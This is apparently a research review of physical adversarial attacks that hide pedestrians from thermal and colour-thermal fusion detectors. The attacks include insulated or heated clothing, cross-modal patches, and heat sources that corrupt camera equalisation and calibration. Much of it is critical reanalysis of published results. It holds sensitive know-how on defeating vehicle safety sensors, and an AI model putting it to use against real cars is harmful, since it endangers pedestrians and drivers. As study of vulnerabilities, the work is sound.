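A thermal camera detects a pattern as differences in emitted and reflected radiation. An attacker can therefore create one by making parts of the clothing or patch warmer or cooler, or by changing their emissivity. These patterns can hold far less detail than printed ones, because heat spreads between neighbouring areas and most materials offer only two or three levels of brightness.

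Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues used small lit bulbs to fool thermal detectors in *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs* (2021). The bulbs are warmer than their surroundings, so they appear as bright spots in the thermal image. In *AdvDisplay* (2025), Li, Wan and colleagues describe this as the first physical attack on thermal detectors but point out that people easily notice glowing bulbs.

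Zhu's team turned to insulation in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022). The insulation keeps body heat from reaching the outside of the garment, so on a cool night the covered areas stay close to air temperature and appear darker than the rest of the body. The team arranged these areas in a pattern resembling a QR code, meant to work from several angles. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches With Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) uses the same principle, but a computer searches for the best shape and position of the insulating patch.

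Unlike a printed colour, insulation works less well in hot weather. When the air is nearly as warm as a person's skin, the insulated areas hardly differ from the rest of the body in a thermal image.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HOTCOLD Block*, used commercially available warming and cooling pastes. These appear in a thermal image as plain light or dark blocks with no texture to adjust, so the researchers optimised the blocks' size, shape and position, using a search method that requires only the detector's scores. In the digital test, on images from the FLIR driving dataset, the blocks lowered the average precision of a YOLOv5 detector from 0.95 to 0.43 and had an ASR of 40%. In the physical test, the ASR was above 90% at 1 and 2 metres but only about 34% at 3 and 4 metres. That test used 112 images, so the result for each distance is based on a few dozen at most.

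The blocks also transferred unevenly across detectors. In digital tests, their attack success rate ranged from 49% against Faster R-CNN to 4.5% against DETR, which uses a different kind of network called a transformer.

AdvDisplay is a board of thermoelectric coolers, small devices that move heat from one face to the other when current flows. Reversing the current reverses the heat flow, so each element can become warmer or cooler than its surroundings, and the attacker can change the pattern without building a new board. A volunteer holding the board 2 metres from the camera evaded YOLOv5 in 96.1% of cases. The rate fell to about 42% at 5 metres, and it was 12 percentage points lower outdoors than indoors. The researchers estimate that the device needs nearly 200 watts, which makes it much less practical to carry than a printed shirt.

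In the AdvDisplay tests, the physical rate was twice the digital rate of 48%. The warming and cooling pastes also had higher physical than digital rates at close range. The digital tests used many different pedestrians in street images, whereas the main physical results come from volunteers standing very close to the camera, so the comparison doesn't show that heat patterns become stronger in the real world. The physical tests also used a phone attachment with only 160 × 120 pixels, and a detector fine-tuned on images from a better camera may do worse on its pictures. Li and colleagues had a second volunteer stand in view without a board, and their example pictures show the detector finding that person, but they give no miss rate for this control.

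The low resolution also makes it hard to predict the range of the attack. Li and colleagues say the attack weakens with distance because the camera could not record the board's details. With the same field of view, a camera that produces images 640 pixels wide would record as much detail at 20 metres as theirs did at 5. The pattern might therefore work from farther away against a car with a better thermal camera than these tests suggest. However, the better camera would also record the person in more detail, and neither study tested beyond 5 metres.

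Comparisons between thermal attacks need some caution. Wei and colleagues simulated the bulbs and the insulated clothing on the same images as their own blocks and found that average precision fell to 0.85 with the bulbs and 0.71 with the clothing. Li's team repeated the comparison and got 0.84 and 0.64. In both papers, the bulbs did little better than a random pattern, which gave about 0.87. But each team's method performed best in its own comparison, and the warming and cooling blocks, which had lowered average precision to 0.43 in Wei's test, lowered it only to 0.54 in Li's. The simulations also cannot show how well the original bulbs or clothing would work on a real person.

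### Why a pattern for one camera barely affects the other

A colour print changes how much visible light the fabric reflects at each wavelength, but a thermal camera does not record that light. Two parts of a shirt look the same to it if they have the same temperature and emissivity and reflect the same surroundings, whatever their colours. Ordinary dyes usually change the emissivity of cloth very little, so the print almost disappears in the thermal image. Sunlight can make it faintly visible by warming dark areas more than light ones, but that effect fades after sunset, when the thermal camera is most useful.

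A heat pattern is similarly hard to pick up in a colour image, because warming a patch of cloth by a few degrees does not change its colour. When Wei and colleagues covered their pastes with another garment, the pastes disappeared from the colour image but remained visible in the thermal one. Bulbs and large boards affect the colour image more, because bulbs give off visible light and a large board covers part of the body. Covering someone's body can be enough to make a colour detector miss them occasionally, as happened with the random-noise patch.

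This separation is the reason to hope that fusion will resist these attacks. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that a result from a colour camera alone may be weak evidence about a night-time system that also uses a thermal camera. In the earlier example, the colour detector misses 40% of pedestrians at night and the thermal detector misses 10%. If their errors are independent, a car that brakes when either camera detects a pedestrian misses 4%. If printed clothing raises the colour detector's misses to 86% and leaves the thermal detector unaffected, the car misses 0.86 × 0.10, or 8.6%. Even if the clothing always fooled the colour detector, the car would miss only the 10% that the thermal detector misses.

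The benefit depends on how the car combines the two cameras. If it brakes only when both detectors agree, the same clothing raises the miss rate from 46% to about 87%. In a mid-fusion network, the effect depends on how much weight the network gives the colour branch. Both calculations assume that the clothing leaves the thermal image unchanged. This is reasonable for an ordinary print, but not for an object designed to fool both cameras.

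## Can one object hide a person from both cameras?

The safety argument for using two cameras is redundancy. If each camera's detector misses 10% of pedestrians and the errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only 1% of the time.

An object that works on both cameras breaks the independence. Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred wears clothing that always hides them from both detectors. Each detector's own miss rate rises only from 10% to 10.9%, a change that testers could easily overlook. But the share of pedestrians whom both detectors miss doubles:

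(99% × 1%) + (1% × 100%) ≈ 2%

Researchers call an attack cross-modal when one object deceives two or more types of sensor at once. To compare such an attack with attacks on a single camera, Kim, Yu and Ro, in *Multispectral Invisible Coating* (2023), pasted patterns into paired colour and thermal images of pedestrians and ran a mid-fusion detector on them. Without any pattern, the detector's average precision was 94.4%. A pattern in the colour image alone lowered it by 11.2 percentage points, and one in the thermal image alone by 13.5. Patterns in both images lowered it by 82.3 points, far more than the sum of the two separate effects, which is about 25. On images from the FLIR driving dataset, the single-camera attacks lowered average precision by 7.4 and 11.6 points, and the joint attack by 56.8. In both tests, the detector could still find most people as long as one of the two images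 had no pattern.

### Two patterns on one body

The simplest cross-modal attack uses a separate pattern for each camera. AdvB, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the first physical attack on visible and thermal detection together, combines printed paper with small bulbs. MAP, a multispectral adversarial patch from 2022, puts a printed patch beside a thermal patch made of materials with different emissivities.

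Two patches side by side take up twice the space of one. Kim and colleagues found that MAP lowered average precision by only 30.6 points when it had to fit into the same area as their own design. With four times the area, it lowered average precision by 80.9 points, almost as much as theirs did.

Kim and colleagues' design saves space by laying the thermal pattern over the printed one. The thermal pattern is made from a film that lets most visible light through but has low emissivity, so a colour camera records the print underneath while a thermal camera records the film. The film changes the print's colours, which they included in their simulation. Zhu's team objects that the film also dims the print and makes the garment more expensive.

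Kim and colleagues had a tailor make a full suit and recorded 5,400 frames of a person wearing it. The wearer turned around 6.5 metres from the camera and also stood at distances between 6 and 12 metres. The results appear only in a chart, without exact success rates, so they are hard to compare with later work. The detector's training also favoured people close to the camera, since most pedestrians in the team's image collection are more than 100 pixels tall. An adult appears that tall in the windscreen camera that Jobert and colleagues built only within about 20 metres.

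The suit has a clear advantage over earlier flat patches such as AdvB and MAP, which, according to Zhu and colleagues, work only when the wearer faces the camera to within about 30 degrees. A pedestrian crossing the road in front of a car is side-on to it, so a flat patch on the chest would be of little use when a missed detection is most dangerous.

### One outline for both images

*Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a patch, called UAP, made of unpatterned white insulation. It appears as a light area in the colour image and a cool area with the same outline in the thermal image. A computer searches for the outline that confuses both detectors, using only the detectors' scores.

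The search must not settle for an outline that fools one detector thoroughly and the other hardly at all. To prevent this, the researchers measure progress against each detector as

d = (original score − current score) / (original score − threshold)

which is 0 if the patch has no effect and reaches 1 when the score falls to the confidence threshold. Suppose outline A achieves 1.2 against the visible detector and 0.4 against the thermal one, while outline B achieves 0.7 and 0.8. A has the higher total, but the thermal detector would still find its wearer easily. The search therefore ranks each outline by its lower value and prefers B. When the researchers ranked outlines by the total instead, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 73.33% to 50.83%.

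That ASR is stricter than most, because an image counts as a success only if both detectors miss the person. On 120 image pairs from the LLVIP surveillance collection, the ASR was 73.33% for a pair of YOLOv3 detectors and 69.17% for a pair of Faster R-CNN detectors. The team chose images in which the detectors reliably found the person, so few of the misses would have happened without the attack. In a longer version of the paper, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) also let the computer choose the patch's position. This raised the ASR against YOLOv3 to 83.33%, the highest rate among six types of detector; the lowest was 67.5%. Ordinary shapes such as squares and triangles averaged about 5%, although a circle reached 15%.

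These digital rates overstate the attack's strength in one respect, because the computer fitted a new outline to each image, whereas a pedestrian has to wear the same patch in every frame. The computer could try up to 30 candidates in each of 200 rounds, or about 6,000 outlines per image.

In the physical test, the attack success rate was 73.5% for a person standing indoors and facing the cameras from 4 metres away. It fell to 46.5% at an angle of 30 degrees and to 57% outdoors. Each rate comes from about 200 frames of a single 20-second recording, and successive frames are nearly identical because the person barely moves. The main paper does not report how often the detector missed the same person without the patch.

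Zhu and colleagues later tested this patch from all sides and at up to 15 metres. Depending on the detector, people wearing it went undetected in 21% to 33% of images, compared with 9% to 20% for people in ordinary clothes. Zhu's team was testing a rival method, but their result fits the steep drop at 30 degrees in the original test.

### Colour, heat and emissivity

CDUPatch (Long, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses one coloured pattern to produce a matching thermal pattern, because sunlight warms dark colours more than light ones. It mainly targets detectors that look down from drones. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) point out that such patches need extreme contrasts, such as black and white blocks, which people notice immediately. The patches also need sunshine to produce the thermal pattern.

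Some of the CDUPatch researchers have since used electric heating instead of sunlight. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary-looking black T-shirt with dyes that change colour when warm. Switching on the heating changes how the shirt appears to both cameras. The shirt is meant to evade surveillance rather than to be used in traffic.

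Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, published in August, take a different approach to the weather. They argue that patterns made of warm and cool areas are unreliable because sun, wind and air temperature keep changing them. Their patch instead combines materials with different emissivities, all at roughly the same temperature. The calculation rests on the Stefan-Boltzmann law, under which a surface emits

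j = ε · σ · T⁴

where σ is a constant and T is the absolute temperature. If two materials have the same temperature, the ratio of their emissions depends only on their emissivities. On a warmer day both emit more, but the ratio stays the same.

This argument leaves out the radiation that the materials reflect. With the radiation formula from the first section, the difference between two materials at the same temperature is

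ΔL = (ε₁ − ε₂) · [U(T) − L_in]

If the patch's two materials have emissivities of 0.9 and 0.2, and its temperature corresponds to a brightness of 100, they would differ in brightness by 70 without reflections. If the surroundings have a brightness of 60, the difference falls to 28, and if they have a brightness of 100, it disappears. Huang and colleagues mention reflections but treat them as minor because they assume the target is warmer than its surroundings. That is reasonable for a person on a cold night but not for one between warm walls on a hot evening, although the thermal camera would then have trouble finding the person in any clothes. The same limit applies to Kim's suit and any other garment that relies on low emissivity.

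The reported tests of the patch are simulations, and most use vehicles in aerial images. On LLVIP, the only pedestrian dataset, the attack success rate ranged from 72.2% to 86.1% across five detectors, while patches with random materials reached at most 16.5%. The team also simulated Wei's shape-only patch on LLVIP and got 52.0% against YOLOv3, well below the 83.33% that Wei's team reported. In a separate test with snow, desert and city scenes at night, the new patch's success rates fell to between 53.5% and 59.0%.

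It is also doubtful that those headline rates count only cases in which both detectors fail. In a test of their method's individual parts, Huang and colleagues reported separate rates for the full patch against YOLOv5, 64.2% in visible images and 76.8% in thermal ones. A joint rate in that test could not exceed 64.2%, because every joint failure includes a failure of the visible detector. Yet the main results for YOLOv5 are between 72.0% and 86.1% on all three image collections. The rates for YOLOv11 show the same discrepancy.

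### Moving a person between the two images

A fused detector usually relies on a person appearing at the same place in both images. In September 2026, Zhu, Ming and colleagues targeted this alignment with a method called CamoShift. A patch that looks like rust, dried mud or a stain disguises the attack in the colour image. The software then cuts the target out of the thermal image, fills the hole with a plausible background and pastes the target back a short distance away. The detector therefore has to combine the target in one image with background in the other.

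Clothing cannot produce this displacement, which requires editing the thermal image. The attack is therefore better evidence of a weakness in fusion than of what a pedestrian could wear. The researchers present the shift as a model of the mismatch that arises when two cameras differ in exposure, frame rate or readout time. The maximum shift in each direction is 12 to 48 pixels, depending on the size of the target.

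Shifts close to the lower limit can happen by accident. If two cameras take their pictures 50 milliseconds apart, someone walking across the road at 1.5 metres per second moves 7.5 centimetres between them. At a distance of 10 metres, that is eight or nine pixels in Jobert's thermal camera, and the gap between the lenses can add about 11 more. Engineers would have reason to make fusion tolerate such shifts even if nobody attacked it.

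### Clothing that divides its surface between the cameras

The strongest physical evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose results for ordinary clothing appeared in the first section. Their garment avoids both the bulk of side-by-side patches and the dimming of layered ones. Every small area of it serves one camera or the other. It is either printed fabric, whose colours form the visible pattern, or a thin reflective film, which looks cool to a thermal camera. In simplified form, area i of the garment has the appearance

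Xᵢ = pᵢ · [print colour, body heat] + (1 − pᵢ) · [film colour, film brightness]

where pᵢ is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. The designer can choose any colour for the print but has to accept the film as it is. Every area that goes to the thermal pattern is lost to the printed one, so designing the two patterns separately and then combining them would damage both.

Optimising the colours and materials together is difficult because a computer can adjust a colour in tiny steps, but an area cannot be 55% fabric and 45% film. If the program allows such mixtures during the search and rounds them off only at the end, it tunes the colours to a garment that nobody can make. Zhu and colleagues instead round off a random selection of areas to a single material at every step. The program adjusts the colours in those areas and the choice of material in the rest, then draws a new selection. In digital tests,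 this procedure raised the ASR from between 46% and 88%, depending on the detector, to at least 98.8% for every detector.

The team rendered the clothing on a 3D model of a person, from all sides and at distances from 2.5 to 20 metres, and pasted the result into 500 image pairs from the FLIR driving dataset. They made white-box attacks on Chen and colleagues' early-, mid- and late-fusion detectors and on a pair of independent YOLOv11 detectors. The average attack success rate was 99.6%.

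For the physical test, five volunteers appeared in groups of two to four, indoors and outdoors, between morning and nightfall. A phone and a professional thermal camera recorded them at the same time, from every side and from 2 to 15 metres away. The team took 5,220 image pairs, one per second, from 116 videos. The table gives the share of people each detector missed.

| Detector | Digital: adversarial clothing | Physical: ordinary clothing | Physical: random pattern | Physical: shape-only patch | Physical: adversarial clothing |
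|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 100.0% | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Mid fusion | 100.0% | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 99.8% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Independent, visible | 98.8% | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Independent, thermal | 99.4% | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

In physical tests, the detectors missed people wearing the adversarial clothing 71.0% of the time on average, compared with about 14% for ordinary clothing. Clothes with random, unoptimised patterns also had printed and thermal areas, but the detectors missed their wearers about as often as people in ordinary clothes. The effect therefore comes from how the pattern is arranged, and an odd-looking or partly reflective outfit is evidently not enough.

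Late fusion did worst, although it runs a complete detector for each camera and might seem the safest of the three fused designs. The way it combines scores may be part of the reason. With Chen's formula, a visible score of 0.65 and a thermal score of 0.3 give

(0.65 × 0.3) / (0.65 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.7) ≈ 0.44

At a threshold of 0.6, the visible detector alone would have found this person, but the fused system discards the detection. If the software includes low-confidence boxes in the fusion, an attacker can gain more by lowering one detector's confidence than by preventing it from producing a box at all, because the formula would ignore a detector with no box. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

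The physical test provides only limited evidence about cars. Its greatest distance was 15 metres, at which an adult would be about 136 pixels tall in Jobert's thermal camera. That camera should be able to recognise people much farther away, but the test doesn't show whether the attack would work at 50 metres or fail completely. The scenes also seem to have been fairly bright, because the visible detector missed only 9.4% of people in ordinary clothing. On an unlit road it would miss many more, so the printed half of the pattern would hardly matter and the wearer would depend on the thermal half.

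The overlap limit was 50%, so a badly drawn box around the wearer counted as a miss. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the 2023 camouflage study by Hu and colleagues, in which a limit of 10%, a stricter test of the attack, removed most of one texture's apparent success. The new clothing's success rate may fall much less, but the results of the physical tests would be more convincing if they were reported at both limits.

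### How often do both detectors fail together?

The 71.0% average counts the two independent detectors separately, so it does not show how often the clothing defeats both at once, which is what matters for redundancy. The main paper does not report this joint rate for the physical test, but the two separate rates limit what it can be.

The visible detector missed the wearer in 61.2% of images and the thermal detector in 64.4%. Both must have missed the wearer in at least 25.6% of images, because the two rates add up to 125.6%, and in at most 61.2%, the lower of the two rates. If the failures were independent, the figure would be 0.612 × 0.644, or 39.4%. The true figure is probably higher, because distance and viewing angle affect both halves of the pattern at once.

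For ordinary clothing, the same reasoning gives a joint failure rate of at most 9.4%. Even the lowest possible rate for the adversarial clothing is well above this, so the attack weakened the protection that the second camera should provide. In the digital test, each detector missed the wearer in about 99% of images, so both failed together in at least 98.2%.

What these numbers mean for a car depends on its rule for braking:

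| Rule | Misses, ordinary clothing | Misses, adversarial clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either detector finds a person | 0% to 9.4% | 25.6% to 61.2% |
| Brake only if both find a person | 11.6% to 21.0% | 64.4% to 100% |

Even if the true joint rate is at the top of its range, the independent detectors would have missed fewer wearers under the more cautious rule than any of the fused designs, which all missed at least 73.5%. This does not prove that separate detectors are safer, because YOLOv11 is a newer network than the others and also did better with ordinary clothing.

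### Does the clothing work on other detectors?

An attacker in the street is unlikely to have access to a car's software, so Zhu and colleagues also tried their patterns on four detectors that they had not used to create them. They optimised a further "ensemble" pattern against all four original detector designs by minimising a weighted sum of the scores. The success rates in the digital test were as follows.

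| Pattern designed for | Unseen early fusion | Unseen mid fusion | Unseen late fusion | Unseen independent detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 95.4% | 67.8% | 96.2% | 48.6% |
| Mid fusion | 92.4% | 64.4% | 92.1% | 70.6% |
| Late fusion | 91.2% | 71.2% | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| Independent detectors | 87.0% | 42.0% | 78.6% | 70.4% |
| All four (ensemble) | 94.8% | 76.4% | 97.4% | 99.0% |

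These rates are far higher than for most single-camera attacks in the previous section. An attacker would not need to know how the car fuses its images, since a pattern made for one fusion method often worked on another.

The ensemble adds less than the researchers' description suggests. It averaged 91.9% across the four unseen detectors, compared with 87.8% for the late-fusion pattern alone. It did slightly worse than the best single pattern against the unseen early-fusion detector. Its main benefit is that the attacker does not have to guess which pattern will transfer best.

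The unseen mid-fusion detector was the most resistant, but it still missed the wearer in about three quarters of images with the ensemble pattern. It comes from the 2019 work on weakly aligned images and locates each person separately in the two images. This may make it depend less on the two halves of the pattern matching exactly, but one detector is too little evidence to be sure.

All four unseen detectors are fairly old. The early- and late-fusion ones date from 2016, and the independent ones use a transformer design from 2020. But against YOLOv11, the most modern network in the study, patterns designed for early, mid or late fusion succeeded in at most 1% of images. The ensemble pattern reached 96.2%, but YOLOv11 was one of the detectors used to design it. The study therefore contains no example of a pattern that worked on YOLOv11 and was designed without using it.

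Zhu and colleagues also tested transfer with real clothing, but the main paper gives transfer rates only for the digital tests. Even against the detectors the team designed the clothing to fool, the average rate fell from 99.6% on rendered images to 71.0% on recordings. An attacker who has to make real clothes for an unknown detector faces this loss as well as the loss from transfer.

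## Can an attacker defeat the fused detector through one sensor?

Clothing that deceives both cameras is hard to design and make. An attacker could avoid much of that work if deceiving one camera were enough. It was not enough in the tests by Kim and colleagues, where a pattern in one image alone lowered average precision by only 11 to 14 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues state more generally in their clothing study that objects designed for one camera cannot attack detectors that use both.

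Whether an attacker can defeat the fused detector through one sensor depends partly on the type of attack. A pattern on clothing changes only part of one person's image, whereas a heat source can change the whole thermal image or add a figure to it. The damage from a heat source also depends on how much weight the detector gives the thermal camera relative to the colour camera.

### When a low score cancels a high one

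The effect is easiest to calculate for late fusion. The probabilistic ensembling rule of Chen and colleagues, which appeared in the first section, starts from an assumption called conditional independence:

p(x₁, x₂ | y) = p(x₁ | y) · p(x₂ | y)

Here x₁ is the colour image, x₂ is the thermal image and y is the true label, "person" or "background". The assumption means that once we know a person is there, the thermal image tells us nothing more about how that person looks in the colour image. Bayes' rule then gives

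p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(y | x₁) · p(y | x₂) / p(y)

For each label, the software multiplies the two detectors' probabilities, divides by the prior probability p(y), and scales the results to add up to 1. Real images satisfy the independence assumption only roughly, because a distant pedestrian is small in both. The rule seems to work anyway. When Chen and colleagues added a mid-fusion detector, which uses the same two images and so is not independent of the others, the log-average miss rate on KAIST fell from 8.50% to 7.66%.

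With equal priors, the fused odds are the product of the two detectors' odds, where a score s has odds of s / (1 − s). A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, and a score of 0.1 has odds of 1/9. Two scores of 0.9 give odds of 81, or a fused score of about 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give odds of 1, or a fused score of 0.5. If the thermal detector reports no box, the rule treats its score as missing and keeps the colour detector's 0.9. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

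| Colour score | Thermal score | Probabilistic ensembling | Average | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | no box | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.6, the system misses the pedestrian in the second row, even though the colour detector gives a score of 0.9. This result depends on the score below which each detector drops its candidates before fusion, which test reports rarely mention. If that cut-off is 0.2, the thermal detector drops its box and the pedestrian keeps the score of 0.9.

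Darkness makes the attacker's task easier because it lowers the colour score. When the colour score is 0.9, the attacker has to reduce the thermal score to about 0.14 to bring the fused score below 0.6. When the colour score is 0.7, reducing the thermal score to 0.39 is enough.

An attacker can do this without violating conditional independence, because the rule also assumes that each score is an accurate probability, and a fooled detector's score is not. Chen and colleagues found that calibrating the scores was crucial when combining different detectors, but calibration on ordinary images cannot correct the score for a manipulated image.

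The fused score also depends on the prior. Chen and colleagues assume equal priors by default because this worked surprisingly well. Under that assumption, a thermal score of 0.1 is strong evidence against a person. If the software instead assumed that one candidate box in ten contains a person, a thermal score of 0.1 would leave the fused score at 0.9. But the lower prior would also keep false detections, because a colour score of 0.1 would not reduce a thermal score of 0.9 for an empty piece of road.

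Keeping the higher of the two scores also preserves detections of both real and false pedestrians. In ordinary scenes, it is modestly less accurate than probabilistic ensembling. On KAIST at night, Chen and colleagues measured a log-average miss rate of 6.42% with the higher score and 5.45% with probabilistic ensembling. By day, the rates were 13.25% and 10.21%. Averaging did far worse at night, at 15.16%, about twice the thermal detector's rate of 7.76%.

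The colour detector's miss rate at night was 27.42%. A system that detected and ignored a corrupted thermal image would still find most pedestrians, but its miss rate at night would be about five times that of probabilistic ensembling with both cameras.

### How one camera's features can dominate

Early and mid fusion have no separate scores to combine. Somewhere in the network, a layer adds up weighted signals from both cameras, which in its simplest form is

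z = w_V · f_V + w_T · f_T

where f_V and f_T are the strengths of the visible and thermal features and the network learns the weights w_V and w_T in training. As a made-up example, let the weights be 0.5 and 1.5, and let the network report a person when z exceeds 4. A pedestrian at night with f_V = 2 and f_T = 4 gives z = 7, so the network reports them. If an attacker reduces f_T to 1, z falls to 2.5 and the network misses them. A warm shape on an empty road, with f_V = 0 and f_T = 4, gives z = 6, and the network reports a person who does not exist.

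A real network has millions of weights and is not linear, but training still pushes it toward detecting people who appear in only one camera's image. Many people in night images are visible only to the thermal camera, so a network that required a person to appear in both images would score badly.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this weakness early on in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*. They tested MFNet, a network that takes colour and thermal images and labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. White-box changes to only one of the two inputs caused errors. The researchers concluded that a fusion network trained for accuracy does not fully use its second sensor as protection. However, they changed the inputs digitally, and an attacker in the street could not make the same changes with a lamp or a garment.

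CamoShift, a more recent attack by Zhu and colleagues, puts a patch in both images but moves the target in the thermal image only, so its results are only a clue to what a pure single-sensor attack could do. On aerial images of vehicles, adding this shift raised the attack success rate (ASR) against a mid-fusion detector from 44.2% to 60.2%. Against another detector, 93.7% of attacks succeeded by the conventional measure, but only 78.4% also left no detection at the shifted position. In roughly 15% of cases, then, the detector apparently reported a vehicle where the thermal image showed one and the colour image showed background.

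The same study compares CamoShift with several attacks it labels single-modal. Those results provide little evidence about single-sensor attacks, because the researchers gave each visible pattern a thermal counterpart to make the comparison fair.

### How heat can corrupt a thermal image

Bhupathiraju and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of single-sensor attacks on visible-thermal fusion. They used an inexpensive commercial heat source that emits no visible light to attack the camera's optics and image processing rather than the neural network. They studied three effects, one that makes real pedestrians fade and two that create false ones.

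Pedestrians fade because of a weakness in plateau equalisation, which caps the most common brightness levels before it assigns the greys. If temperatures in the scene vary so much that no level has many pixels, the method has nothing to cap, and it spreads the greys evenly:

grey level ≈ 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

I is a pixel's raw reading, and I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest readings in the image. In a scene with readings from 6,000 to 8,000, a pedestrian at 7,400 and the wall behind at 7,000 differ by 51 grey levels. If a very hot object raises the maximum to 16,000, the difference shrinks to 10, although the readings for the pedestrian and the wall haven't changed. The loss of contrast affects the whole image, which is why Bhupathiraju and colleagues measured the same fading wherever the pedestrian stood.

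This vulnerable state occurs in some ordinary traffic. Depending on how the operator sets the camera's limit, 19% to 32% of the images in the FLIR driving dataset would trigger it. Other equalisation methods can also fail. With CLAHE and BBHE, simulated heat sources made thermal-only detectors miss between 66% and 87% of pedestrians.

A false shape can also remain after calibration. Automotive cameras estimate each pixel's drift from a running average of recent images:

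new estimate = ω · latest reading + (1 − ω) · old estimate

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The method relies on the scene changing constantly, so that real objects average out. If a hot object stays in one place for too long, the software mistakes its heat for drift. Once the object is gone, the software continues to subtract heat that is no longer there, and a cool silhouette of the object remains until a later calibration removes it. If the silhouette has a human outline, a detector may report a person. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suspect that the detectors respond to features such as the outlines of arms and legs.

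The third effect is a reflection inside the lens. Radiation from a hot object bounces between the lens surfaces and forms a second, fainter image on the opposite side of the picture's centre. In an ordinary camera, this lens flare usually takes the polygonal shape of the aperture. Thermal cameras typically have circular apertures and lenses that scatter little long-wave radiation, so the reflection keeps the outline of the hot object. If that outline resembles a person, the detector may falsely detect a pedestrian.

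### What happened to the fused detectors

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested the three heat effects on two fused detectors: an early-fusion version of Faster R-CNN with four input channels, and DAMSDet, a mid-fusion network that selects which camera's features to rely on for each object. Before the attack, both detectors had an mAP@50 of at least 0.94 for pedestrians. The researchers added the effects to the thermal images of the FLIR driving dataset and left the colour images unchanged. The table gives the strongest result for each effect.

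| Effect in the thermal image | Measure | Faster R-CNN (early fusion) | DAMSDet (mid fusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faded contrast | Fall in pedestrian mAP@50 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Silhouette after calibration | Detected as a person | 69.7% | 56.4% |
| Reflection in the lens | Detected as a person | 91.1% | 98.0% |

The early-fusion detector lost nearly all its ability to find pedestrians, even though the colour images still showed them and many FLIR images were taken in daytime. The thermal-only Faster R-CNN had fallen from 0.73 to below 0.1, so adding the colour channels gave almost no protection. For cars, mAP@50 fell by only 0.10 in the early-fusion detector and 0.18 in DAMSDet. The researchers suspect that both detectors had learned to expect pedestrians to be bright in the thermal image.

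DAMSDet resisted fading better but did slightly worse with reflections. A network that can choose between cameras may rely on the colour image when the thermal evidence is weak, but this ability is a disadvantage when the thermal evidence is strong and false. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, DAMSDet prioritises thermal features on the assumption that a colour camera fails in poor light.

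Fusion gave some protection against the silhouettes left by calibration. They deceived the thermal-only Faster R-CNN in 100% of images and the fused version in 69.7%.

The fading effect is large in every reported version of the results, but its exact size is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 45% for fusion models, which matches neither 0.80 nor 0.31. It equals the average of the early-fusion detector's losses for pedestrians and cars, (0.80 + 0.10) / 2, but the researchers do not explain the figure. Their guide to the published code lists remaining scores of 0.24 and 0.55, which differ somewhat from what the main text implies.

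A more important limit is that the simulation put every image into the vulnerable state. The researchers inserted the heat source and then applied linear equalisation to the whole test set, but by their own count, at most about a third of the FLIR images would trigger linear equalisation at the limits they examined. The fall of 0.80 therefore measures the effect when the camera is already vulnerable. On an average drive, the same heat source would have less effect in many scenes.

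The results also cannot simply be added together, because the camera state that hides pedestrians best is poorly suited to creating false ones with lens reflections. Linear equalisation dims reflections along with everything else, so the researchers set the camera to avoid it when they measured reflections.

Finally, a simulated artefact appears in the thermal image exactly as intended, whereas a real heat source may be out of focus, partly hidden or also visible to the colour camera. The evidence that an attacker can defeat a fused detector through one camera is therefore strong for edited images but indirect for attacks on the road.

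### Road tests with the thermal camera alone

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested real heat sources outdoors, but with thermal-only detectors. They mounted three commercial thermal cameras on a small ground robot and on a car driven at 40 km/h, then ran three networks, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, on the recordings.

In a stationary test at night, all three networks detected a crossing pedestrian at least 96% of the time without the heat source. When the heat source was present, they missed the pedestrian in every image from two of the three cameras. Detection was better with the third camera, which uses its maker's own equalisation method, but reached only 46% at best. Daytime results were similar.

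The effect persisted at 40 km/h. With one camera, all three networks missed a person standing near the heat source in 100% of images. With the second, the miss rate was 93% for Faster R-CNN and 100% for the other two. With the third, it ranged from 43% to 78%. These figures are more convincing than most in this field because YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 used a low confidence threshold of 0.25, which makes people harder to hide. However, for the stationary night test, the researchers had set one of the cameras to imitate a scene with very varied temperatures, so its 100% miss rate in that test shows how badly it fails in the vulnerable state but not how often it enters that state.

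During a 500-metre drive at 40 km/h, the silhouettes left by calibration still caused the networks to report a false pedestrian in at least 91.8%, 83.6% and 55.1% of images, depending on the camera. Each silhouette stays at the same place and size in the image for the whole drive, about 45 seconds. A real person could look like that only by moving along with the car at 40 km/h. A detector that processes each image separately cannot detect this, but software that tracks objects over time might.

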